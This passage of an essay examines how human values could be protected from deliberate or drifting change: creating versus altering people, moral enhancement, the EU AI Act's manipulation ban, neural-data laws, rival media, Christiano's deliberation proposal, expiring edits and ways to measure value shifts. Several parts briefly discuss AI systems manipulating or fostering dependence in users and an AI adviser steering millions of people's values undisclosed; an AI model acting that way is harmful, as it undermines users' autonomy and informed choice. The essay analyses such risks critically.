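We are glad that the ancient Greeks did not fix Greek values permanently, but we would have been glad of whatever values we had. Carlsmith therefore asks whether Aristotle, after reflection, would be glad that we did not keep his. If an honest conversation would convince him that nobody is a slave by nature, then preventing abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards. This applies the earlier-self test to a whole civilisation. The argument gives even people who care only about their own values a reason to leave their descendants some freedom.

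That reason no longer holds if Hanson is right that past values changed mostly without reasoning, and if the Greeks would still be horrified after reflecting on the result. A Greek who cared about the future would then have had good reason to try to control it, and so would people today. Carlsmith thinks this makes it awkward for Hanson to use the Greeks as an example of why we should not interfere. He still shares some of Hanson's discomfort about controlling future people's values and thinks we should take it seriously.

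Much also depends on how Aristotle reflects. A month with abolitionists might leave him with the opposite view from a month with clever defenders of slavery, and an AI that out-argues champion debaters could perhaps lead him to either. So even if we consult the earlier self, someone still has to judge which kind of reflection counts.

### Creating people and altering them

Carlsmith thinks Lewis confuses changing a person with influencing which people will exist. He imagines a boulder rolling towards a button that will create Alice, who wants only to make paperclips. A bystander diverts it to another button, which creates Bob, who loves joy and beauty and is glad to be alive. The bystander has decided what the next person will value without rewiring anyone's brain. Most influence on distant generations works this way, because even small changes in when people meet and have children change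 who is born.

Carlsmith doesn't think Bob is a slave either. Bob thinks for as long as he likes and then chooses joy because he loves it. Everyone's values have causes they did not choose, and Carlsmith sees no reason why Bob should be less free because one of those causes was another person's decision.

If the ruling families selected embryos that would grow up to enjoy service, they would not override anyone's existing values, unlike families that put implants in adults. But Carlsmith says that a dictator who filled the future with happy, loyal copies of himself could still be a tyrant. People who create others may owe them rights and resources, third parties may have good reason to object, and the creators may be wrong about what they themselves would endorse. He leaves open exactly when creating people with chosen values becomes wrong.

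Emulations would blur the distinction between creating a person and altering one. Suppose an employer copies an emulated woman and edits the copy to love obedience before running it for the first time. In a sense he has created someone new. But the copy has the woman's memories, and she might have refused the edit if he had asked her. Calling the copy a new person looks more like a way to avoid needing her consent than a justification for the edit.

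Carlsmith does not think that leaving future values entirely to chance and natural selection is clearly better, since nature also produced smallpox and dementia. But he thinks civilisation needs to become far wiser before it makes any choice it cannot reverse.

### Does it matter whether the change comes through words or through the brain?

Suppose a course of lectures could make a man content to be a servant, and an implant could make him equally content. Many people would consider the implant worse. The philosopher Neil Levy, in *The presumption against direct manipulation* (2010), examines the objections behind this preference for traditional ways of changing minds. Under his own parity principle, the means are morally irrelevant in themselves, and what matters is how the change affects the person.

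One version of the ethical parity principle assumes that a person's mind literally extends into the notebooks and devices she thinks with, so tampering with her diary could be as serious as tampering with her brain. *Neuroethics and the Ethical Parity Principle* (2014) rejects this version and substantially modifies a second one.

The legal scholars Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel defend a right to mental self-determination and think the means do matter. They argue that direct interventions bypass the abilities a person normally uses to examine an influence, so she has less control over the result and it reflects less of who she is. Levy replies that influences that pass through a person's psychology can damage her control just as much, and that some direct interventions are harmless, perhaps including a pill against a smoker's unwanted craving. He adds that, for the foreseeable future,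 indirect influences threaten autonomy far more often than direct ones.

Focquaert and Schermer, in *Moral Enhancement: Do Means Matter Morally?* (2015), agree with Bublitz that every intervention, including a conversation, begins by causing a physical process in the brain. A physical effect alone therefore cannot distinguish manipulation from improvement. Focquaert and Schermer attach more importance to how much control people have and whether they take an active part in the change.

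*Three Rationales for a Legal Right to Mental Integrity* (Douglas and Forsberg, 2021) describes a barista who secretly puts a mild antidepressant in a gloomy customer's coffee, and another who secretly gives a wheezy customer an equally mild asthma drug. Both interfere with the customer's body to a similar degree, but giving the antidepressant seems more seriously wrong, or wrong in a different way. This suggests a separate duty not to interfere with minds. But Levy could accept such a duty, because the example compares effects on the mind with effects on the lungs, not two ways of producing the same mental change.

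In *Protecting Minds* (2026), Douglas defends a right against some influences that change a person's mental states through processes that don't respond to the reasons for or against the change. Secretly giving someone a mind-altering drug would violate this right. Subliminal images could also violate it, as could the randomised prizes in computer games that condition players to keep playing.

In the case of the servants, the best way to separate acceptable influence from manipulation seems to be to ask whether the influence would work equally well with a bad argument. A servant who hears an argument for her place in society can find a mistake in it and reject the conclusion. An implant would make her accept her place however bad the argument was, and a school that makes children recite slogans and punishes questions may do the same. Schooling can therefore be manipulation or acceptable influence,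 depending on whether children can question what they are taught.

Interfering with someone's mind may be more serious when it changes an important mental state. In a blog post about his book, *Thomas Douglas's "Protecting Minds"* (2026), Douglas suggests that a mental state can be important because many others depend on it, as with trust in the scientific method, or because the person identifies with it, as with an attachment to a friend who died long ago. Basic values are usually important in both ways, so changing them without consent would be a grave interference. He is unsure whether side effects count, such as a passion for model trains caused by a drug that someone secretly gave you to treat gloom.

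Even if the worst schools wrong each person as much as the implant does, the implant is more dangerous to a society because it could restore a servant's contentment every time she began to doubt.

### Making people morally better

Some philosophers want to use biology to improve people's morals. *Moral Enhancement Using Non-invasive Brain Stimulation* traces the idea to the brain-stimulation pioneer José Delgado, who hoped that education and biomedical methods together would produce a "psycho-civilized society" with less violence. Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu revived the idea in 2008. They argue that science keeps increasing people's power to do harm while their moral motives lag behind, and that society should look for ways to strengthen altruism and the sense of justice.

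Thomas Douglas makes a more limited argument in *Moral Enhancement* (2008). He imagines a man called Smith who has some bad motives and could take a pill that weakens the emotion behind them, such as an aversion to another race. The pill has no harmful side effects, and Smith takes it freely and for no bad reason. Douglas argues that it is morally permissible for Smith to take the pill under these conditions. No drug so far clearly meets the conditions. Citalopram, for instance, made volunteers more reluctant to hurt themselves as well as strangers. Because the argument assumes that Smith chooses freely, it does not support a government putting such a pill in the water supply.

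John Harris objects that being good requires the "freedom to fall", so people would deserve no credit for being kind if a drug made cruelty impossible. Savulescu and Persson respond with an imaginary God Machine, which monitors everyone's thoughts and intervenes only when someone is about to do something gravely wrong, such as commit murder. It would take away a little freedom, but they think the lives it saved could be worth more. *Moral enhancement and the good life* similarly treats Harris's worry as one about a trade-off, in which people might behave better but lose so much autonomy that their lives went much worse. Others could agree about the loss and still think moral enhancement worthwhile.

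*Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle* discusses another reply from Douglas, that people already manage their emotions without reasoning. An unfaithful husband avoids situations that tempt him, and someone who feels too little for the world's poor sets up his television to show him their suffering regularly. Few would say that either has lost an important freedom. But both chose the influence, so the examples support voluntary enhancement much better than they support a machine that watches everyone.

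### Whose morality?

Anyone planning to improve a whole population would have to decide what counts as better. Schaefer (2014), in *Moral Enhancement and Moral Disagreement*, calls an enhancement direct if it aims to make people conform to what the enhancer believes is right. He opposes direct enhancement partly because the enhancer may be wrong, and partly because disagreement is valuable in itself and helps people find mistakes. For most of recorded history, a programme to instil the prevailing morality would have taught people to accept slavery.

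Dissent matters because any programme for changing values could instil a serious moral error. Suppose the chance of this is 30 percent. If the whole world adopts one programme, there is a 30 percent chance that nobody is left to object. If ten societies choose independently, the chance that all of them instil the error is 0.3¹⁰, or about 6 in a million. Real societies share many blind spots, as they did over slavery, so variety would protect them less than this calculation suggests.

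The ruling families could call their implant a moral enhancement too. They would not have to invent a new virtue to do so, because many societies already admire deference to superiors.

One response is to let each person decide what counts as moral. According to *Rage against the authority machines*, Persson and Savulescu have also described moral enhancement as strengthening people's disposition to do what they think they morally ought to do. Such enhancement would not impose a particular moral code, but it would make an inquisitor who sincerely believed he ought to burn heretics burn more of them.

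Schaefer prefers indirect enhancement, which helps people reason better and act on their own judgements without telling them what to conclude. He considers ordinary education, including philosophy, one of the best methods available. *Towards a systematic evaluation of moral bioenhancement* suggests that drugs or brain stimulation could play a similar role if they supported moral learning and left room for reflection and effort. Ideally, this would avoid most of the objections about freedom and disagreement.

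Schaefer claims only that better reasoning tends to make people morally better. It might just make a clever tyrant more effective. But the ruling families would have reason to avoid indirect enhancement, because servants who reasoned better would be more likely to ask why they were servants.

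## If human nature is not the limit, what else could protect a society's values?

If a firm in the European Union sold the ruling families an AI-controlled implant that made servants content, a court might well find this illegal, but only if it found that the servants had suffered significant harm. A change in someone's values does not clearly count as harm, and few existing laws aim to protect people's values. If biology doesn't protect them either, societies will have to rely on a mix of rights, institutions and technical devices, most of which work against only some ways of changing minds.

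### Europe's ban on manipulative AI

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, has banned some kinds of manipulation since 2 February 2025. Article 5(1)(a) applies only if all four of these conditions hold:

- Someone puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
- The system deploys "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
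- The techniques have the aim or effect of distorting people's behaviour by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision", so that they decide something they otherwise would not have.
- This causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, "significant harm" to them or to other people.

According to the European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, manipulation by an AI can be illegal even if nobody intended it, for example if the AI learned it from its training data. A firm could break the law if its companion app made users so dependent that some were likely to harm themselves. It could be fined up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

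Most of the value change that AI might cause would still fall outside the ban. The Commission lists physical, psychological, financial and economic harm. A user who comes to care more about status and less about her friends has not obviously suffered any of these. The effect on a person's decisions must also be substantial. If an assistant shifted the values of hundreds of millions of people by a tenth of a standard deviation each, it might not appreciably impair anyone's decisions.

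The ban also does not cover "lawful persuasion", which probably includes much of what AI did to out-argue champion debaters. False claims can count as deception, but the Commission is lenient when an AI simply makes a mistake, if the firm has warned users and taken precautions.

A court could interpret the ban more broadly. Recital 29, part of the Act's preamble, mentions harms that build up over time, and the Commission considers lasting or irreversible harm more likely to be significant. If judges counted an unwanted change of values as psychological harm, both points would help the victim. But the Commission wants authorities to interpret the bans narrowly because the fines are high.

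The Act is weakest against governments. Its exception for national security applies even to the bans, as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out. Each member state also decides to what extent its public authorities can be fined. The Act doesn't cover a one-sided textbook written without AI.

Authorities have been able to enforce the EU AI Act's bans since August 2025. By early 2026 none had announced any action, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. An amendment adds two more bans from 2 December 2026, but they concern AI-generated sexual images (*EU AI Act prohibited practices*).

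### Brain data and freedom of thought

Laws about the brain mostly restrict reading it. In 2021 Chile amended its constitution to require that the law protect brain activity and the information from it. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had promoted the amendment, then bought a headset from the American company Emotiv to record his brain waves, and sued the company over its handling of his data. In August 2023 Chile's Supreme Court ordered Emotiv to delete the data and told the authorities to examine the device. The headset could not change Girardi's values, so the court did not have to decide how the constitution would apply to a device that could do so.

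Colorado and California passed laws on neural data in 2024, and Montana and Connecticut followed in 2025. These laws give people some control over what companies do with recordings of their nervous systems, but do not regulate stimulation. California's law also excludes anything a company infers from other kinds of data, so it does not cover an AI assistant that works out a user's fears from her messages. These laws could slow down someone who needed to read a brain before editing it, but they would not restrict the use of drugs to change people's values.

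The UN's cultural agency, UNESCO, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. Among other things, it warns against non-medical use on children, whose brains are still developing. Children are the right group to worry about if young people's values change most easily. But the recommendation does not bind governments.

The human right to freedom of thought comes closest to protecting values themselves. Article 18 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights guarantees it, and the UN committee that interprets the treaty said in 1993 that states may not limit it in any way. In a 2021 report, Ahmed Shaheed, then the UN's expert on freedom of religion or belief, argued that it includes freedom from having one's thoughts impermissibly altered. But courts have rarely decided cases on this right alone, so there is little case law distinguishing persuasion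 from impermissible alteration.

Courts have ruled more often on schools. In 1976 the European Court of Human Rights let Denmark keep compulsory sex education but held that states may not indoctrinate children against their parents' convictions. Nazi Germany's schools would likely have broken this rule. But the rule protects parents, so it does little for a child whose parents do the indoctrinating.

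All these rights depend on judges who can overrule the government. North Korea is a party to the covenant.

### Rival sources and separate communities

Independent news can weaken propaganda even when the state controls most of the media. During Russia's 1999 parliamentary election, NTV was the only national television channel independent of the government. Ruben Enikolopov, Maria Petrova and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya estimated in *Media and Political Persuasion* (2011) that access to NTV cut the vote for the government's party by about 9 percentage points. In 2001, a state-controlled gas company took over the channel.

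The model of children who learn from adults shows why a government would want to suppress independent sources. If every child sees two staged acts of indifference to strangers, only about 5 percent grow up to care about strangers. One honest act of kindness from an independent source raises this to 31 percent, and a second restores the usual 80 percent. But each honest act cancels only one staged act, so a government that stages enough of them can still shift children's values. Rival sources also protect people only if they are independent and people pay attention to them. Ten newspapers that draft their articles with the same AI model may share its leanings, and Beijing students with free access to foreign news mostly ignored it until someone paid them to read it.

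Separate communities offer a different protection. If a shared culture or a popular AI assistant moves most people toward the same values, a community that stays apart keeps the older values alive, and others can see what they have lost. The Amish are an example. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the US Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after the eighth grade, partly because high school would expose them to worldly values. Justice William Douglas objected that the court had considered the parents' wishes but not the children's.

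His objection applies to separate communities in general. Shielding children from outside influence also gives their elders nearly complete control over what the children see. A right to leave helps, but someone who has never heard of another way of life may not think of using it. Such communities also survive only as long as stronger neighbours tolerate them, so they offer little protection against a world government or a superorganism that wants their land.

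### Can people deliberate without competing?

The AI researcher Paul Christiano wants to protect people's values from competition without ending the competition. Suppose Alice and Bob lead rival groups. Now, each has to adopt whatever beliefs and habits help them win, and after years of this they may no longer want what they wanted at the start. If they had AI systems that reliably did as they were told, the AIs could make the money and fight the wars while Alice and Bob took their time to work out what they cared about. Later, Alice and Bob would tell the AIs how to use whatever the AIs had gained.

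The proposal directly addresses the worry that selection will produce values nobody chose, because a group could do well without its members having to hold the values that selection favors. It is also less demanding than a truce, which would require rivals to give up their advantages.

Persuasion is a problem for the plan. Alice and Bob need to talk, because each knows things the other does not, but every conversation is also a chance to manipulate. They could agree not to manipulate each other, or they could think separately for a long time and then meet again, but by then they might not trust each other. Christiano admits that he has no clean solution. Timing is also a problem. If they deliberate slowly while their AIs compete quickly, one of them may become far more powerful before they agree, and will then have less reason to compromise.

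Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, doubts that people would deliberate well even if the plan worked. He suggests that good habits of reasoning spread largely because societies that lacked them were conquered or fell behind. Beliefs also signal loyalty and status, so without outside pressure they may drift as fashions do. People now argue partly to win allies and advance their careers, and nobody knows what would motivate them once AIs competed in their place.

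Christiano agrees that competition is a useful check on people's thinking and finds the prospect of losing it scary. But he sees little evidence that whole societies get permanently stuck in bad reasoning. He guesses that poor deliberation would lose about 20 percent of the future's potential value, half of it through mistakes that the wisest people alive today could avoid. Competition might prevent half of those avoidable mistakes, which would save about 5 percent of the potential value. Dai thinks the total loss from poor deliberation could easily exceed 50 percent.

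These are guesses, and history does not settle the matter because no society has ever been free of competition. Hanson's argument that cultures decay when selection weakens would support Dai's view. But competition rewards accurate beliefs about weapons and harvests much more reliably than it rewards good values, so it may be a poor check on mistakes about values.

Christiano also told Dai in an earlier exchange that he thinks the main obstacle to preventing drift is that most people do not care about preventing it. Arrangements for careful reflection will not help people who do not want to reflect.

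### Assistants that warn, and records of earlier values

An AI assistant could check a persuader's claims, point out what a message leaves out and tell the user who paid for it. This would be most useful against the kind of persuasion that experiments have found to work, which is making many factual claims faster than a human listener can check them.

Warnings alone may achieve little. In *Psychological Inoculation Improves Resilience Against Misinformation on Social Media* (2022), Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues showed YouTube users short videos about common manipulation tricks. Viewers became about 5 percent better at recognising the tricks, a useful but modest gain. A machine that detects manipulation may also raise too many false alarms. Suppose one message in 200 is manipulative, and an assistant catches 90 percent of these but wrongly flags 5 percent of the others. Out of 10,000 messages,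 it would flag 45 manipulative ones and about 500 harmless ones. Only about 8 percent of its warnings would be right, and its user would soon learn to ignore them.

A more basic problem is that the assistant becomes the most important influence on its user. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, hopes that AI advisers will push back where a good person would, and gently guide users towards more enlightened aims. That may be better than flattery, but if millions of people had the same adviser, its view of which aims are enlightened would change their values, and it would have no reason to warn them about that influence. Getting the warnings from a different company than the advice would help, unless both companies' models favoured the same values.

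Records of earlier values could reveal changes that happened too slowly for anyone to notice. People are bad at remembering what they used to think. Gregory Markus's *Stability and Change in Political Attitudes* (1986) compared the political views Americans gave in 1973 with what the same people recalled of them in 1982, and found that their memories followed their current views more closely than their earlier answers. A woman who had written down at twenty what she cared about, and why, could at least see how much her values had changed and ask whether she had good reasons for the change.

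She might not mind, since she would read the record with her new values. To give the record more force, a society could let people's earlier instructions bind them. Dutch law already allows something similar for people with recurring mental illness, who can agree in advance to compulsory treatment in case they later refuse it. But extending this to values in general would let someone's zealous instructions at twenty override their doubts at fifty, even if they had grown wiser.

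### Edits that expire

If an editor altered someone's brain or software so that she approved of the change, warnings and records would be of little use to her. An edit that wears off would help, because her unedited self could then decide whether to renew it. Some current treatments work roughly like this. The man who developed a passion for Johnny Cash lost it whenever his stimulator's batteries ran down, and his doctors could have asked him then whether he wanted it back.

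Expiry would also protect people against a series of small, rewarded edits. In the earlier example, a person accepted ten edits in a row, each with a reward worth 2, because she judged each one from her latest position. If her old values returned before every decision, she would weigh the total reward against the square of the total change:

net benefit of k edits = 2k − k².

One edit is worth 1 to her, two are worth nothing and ten are worth −80, so she would stop after the first.

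Engineers could undo an edit to an emulation by restoring a saved copy, but this would erase everything the emulation had experienced since the copy was made, which some people would regard as killing it. They could instead try to reverse only the edit and keep the memories, but the memories might carry some of the new values. Nobody can save a copy of a biological brain, and a brain adapts to a drug or an implant over the years, so stopping the drug or turning off the implant may not bring back the person who first agreed to it. If edits were set to expire, employers could make renewing them a condition of keeping a job, and a dictator would choose edits that did not expire.

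### Commitments with an end date

MacAskill proposes a similar rule for institutions. Because AI could one day enforce a law indefinitely, he thinks any major new law or institution should end after a fixed period, such as twenty years, unless people renew it. For emulations that think a thousand times faster than humans, twenty years would feel like twenty thousand, so he suggests the period could instead depend on how much computation has taken place.

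Thomas Jefferson made the same proposal in a letter to James Madison. He wrote that "the earth belongs always to the living generation" and that every law should expire after 19 years. He had calculated from mortality tables that about half the adults alive at any moment would be dead 19 years later. Adults now live longer, so the same turnover takes more than 30 years. If people stopped ageing, this turnover would never happen, and MacAskill suspects that we should then treat people's much later selves as if they were someone else.

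A time limit can also make agreement easier. Intelsat, which built the first global satellite communications network, began under interim agreements. Countries started negotiating permanent ones after five years, and these came into force four years later. MacAskill thinks the temporary start helped bring in countries other than the United States. He recommends the same approach for questions that nobody yet knows how to answer, such as what rights AI systems should have.

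Renewal can become a formality, though. When the US Congress expanded surveillance powers after the attacks of September 11, it put an expiry date on 16 provisions, and in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. MacAskill also notes the risk that rivals will spend huge resources on gaining influence before each renewal. Time limits also work only if the people who vote on renewal can still object. If a regime has used those twenty years to teach or edit everyone into loving it, they will vote to renew it.

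### When protection blocks progress

Any safeguard strong enough to stop bad changes of values could also stop good ones. The United States adopted a temporary safeguard for the slave trade and came close to adopting a permanent one for slavery. Its constitution barred Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808, and no amendment could change this. Congress passed a ban that took effect on the first day it was allowed, but in the meantime traders had brought in tens of thousands of captives, many of them in the last few years. In 1861, hoping to prevent civil war, Congress approved an amendment that would have forbidden any later amendment giving Congress power over slavery in the states, but too few states ratified it.

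There is a strong argument for preferring temporary safeguards whenever people might be wrong about what they are protecting. A bad commitment with a time limit can still do harm, but its opponents can defeat it once the limit passes.

A society could also reduce the danger by protecting people's ability to change their minds, rather than any particular values. Free speech, the right to leave a community and the right to have a mind-edit reversed all do this. So does Christiano's suggestion of restricting some of the binding commitments that AI could make possible. Such rules are still a limited kind of lock-in. Germany's constitution, for example, forbids amendments that would abolish democracy or the protection of human dignity, even if every German wanted one. Most people accept this because it keeps more choices open than it closes, but someone who sincerely believes in theocracy will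 not see it as neutral.

Open procedures also allow a society's values to drift. People could listen to every argument, use no force and still gradually stop caring about strangers, without violating any of these rights. To rule this out, a society would have to make some concern for strangers permanent, and accept the risk that it had defined that concern badly.

### Noticing a change early

Any safeguard works better if people know that their values are changing. The European Social Survey has included a version of Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire every two years since 2002, so Europe has a record of people's values from long before chatbots. But if people across a country start to place more importance on power, the cause could be a recession, a war or an AI assistant, and the national average alone cannot show which.

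Researchers could learn more by comparing people with different exposure:

effect = (change among users) − (change among similar non-users).

This would mislead them if ambitious people were quicker to take up assistants. A better test is possible when a company replaces its model on a known date. If its users' values then shift and the values of a rival's users do not, the new model is a likely cause. The comparison would not detect any leaning that both companies' models shared.

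Detecting small effects requires large samples. Researchers need roughly 16/d² people in each of two groups to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between them. That is 1,600 people per group for a difference of 0.1, and 6,400 for 0.05. The European Social Survey interviews around 1,500 to 2,000 people in a typical country, so it would need to be several times larger to detect a difference of 0.05. It also excludes children under 15, and the youngest children may be the most affected.

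Testing the assistants directly would give an earlier warning. An independent body could give every new model the same few hundred personal dilemmas and record whether its advice favoured achievement, tradition or the welfare of others. Doctors could also ask patients about their values when checking for side effects from drugs and implants.

None of these measurements can show whether a change is bad. Researchers would still have to ask the people who had changed for their reasons, and compare the answers with what the same people had said before. The government would also have to let the researchers publish the results. And they would have to begin while there are still enough people who do not use assistants to compare with those who do.
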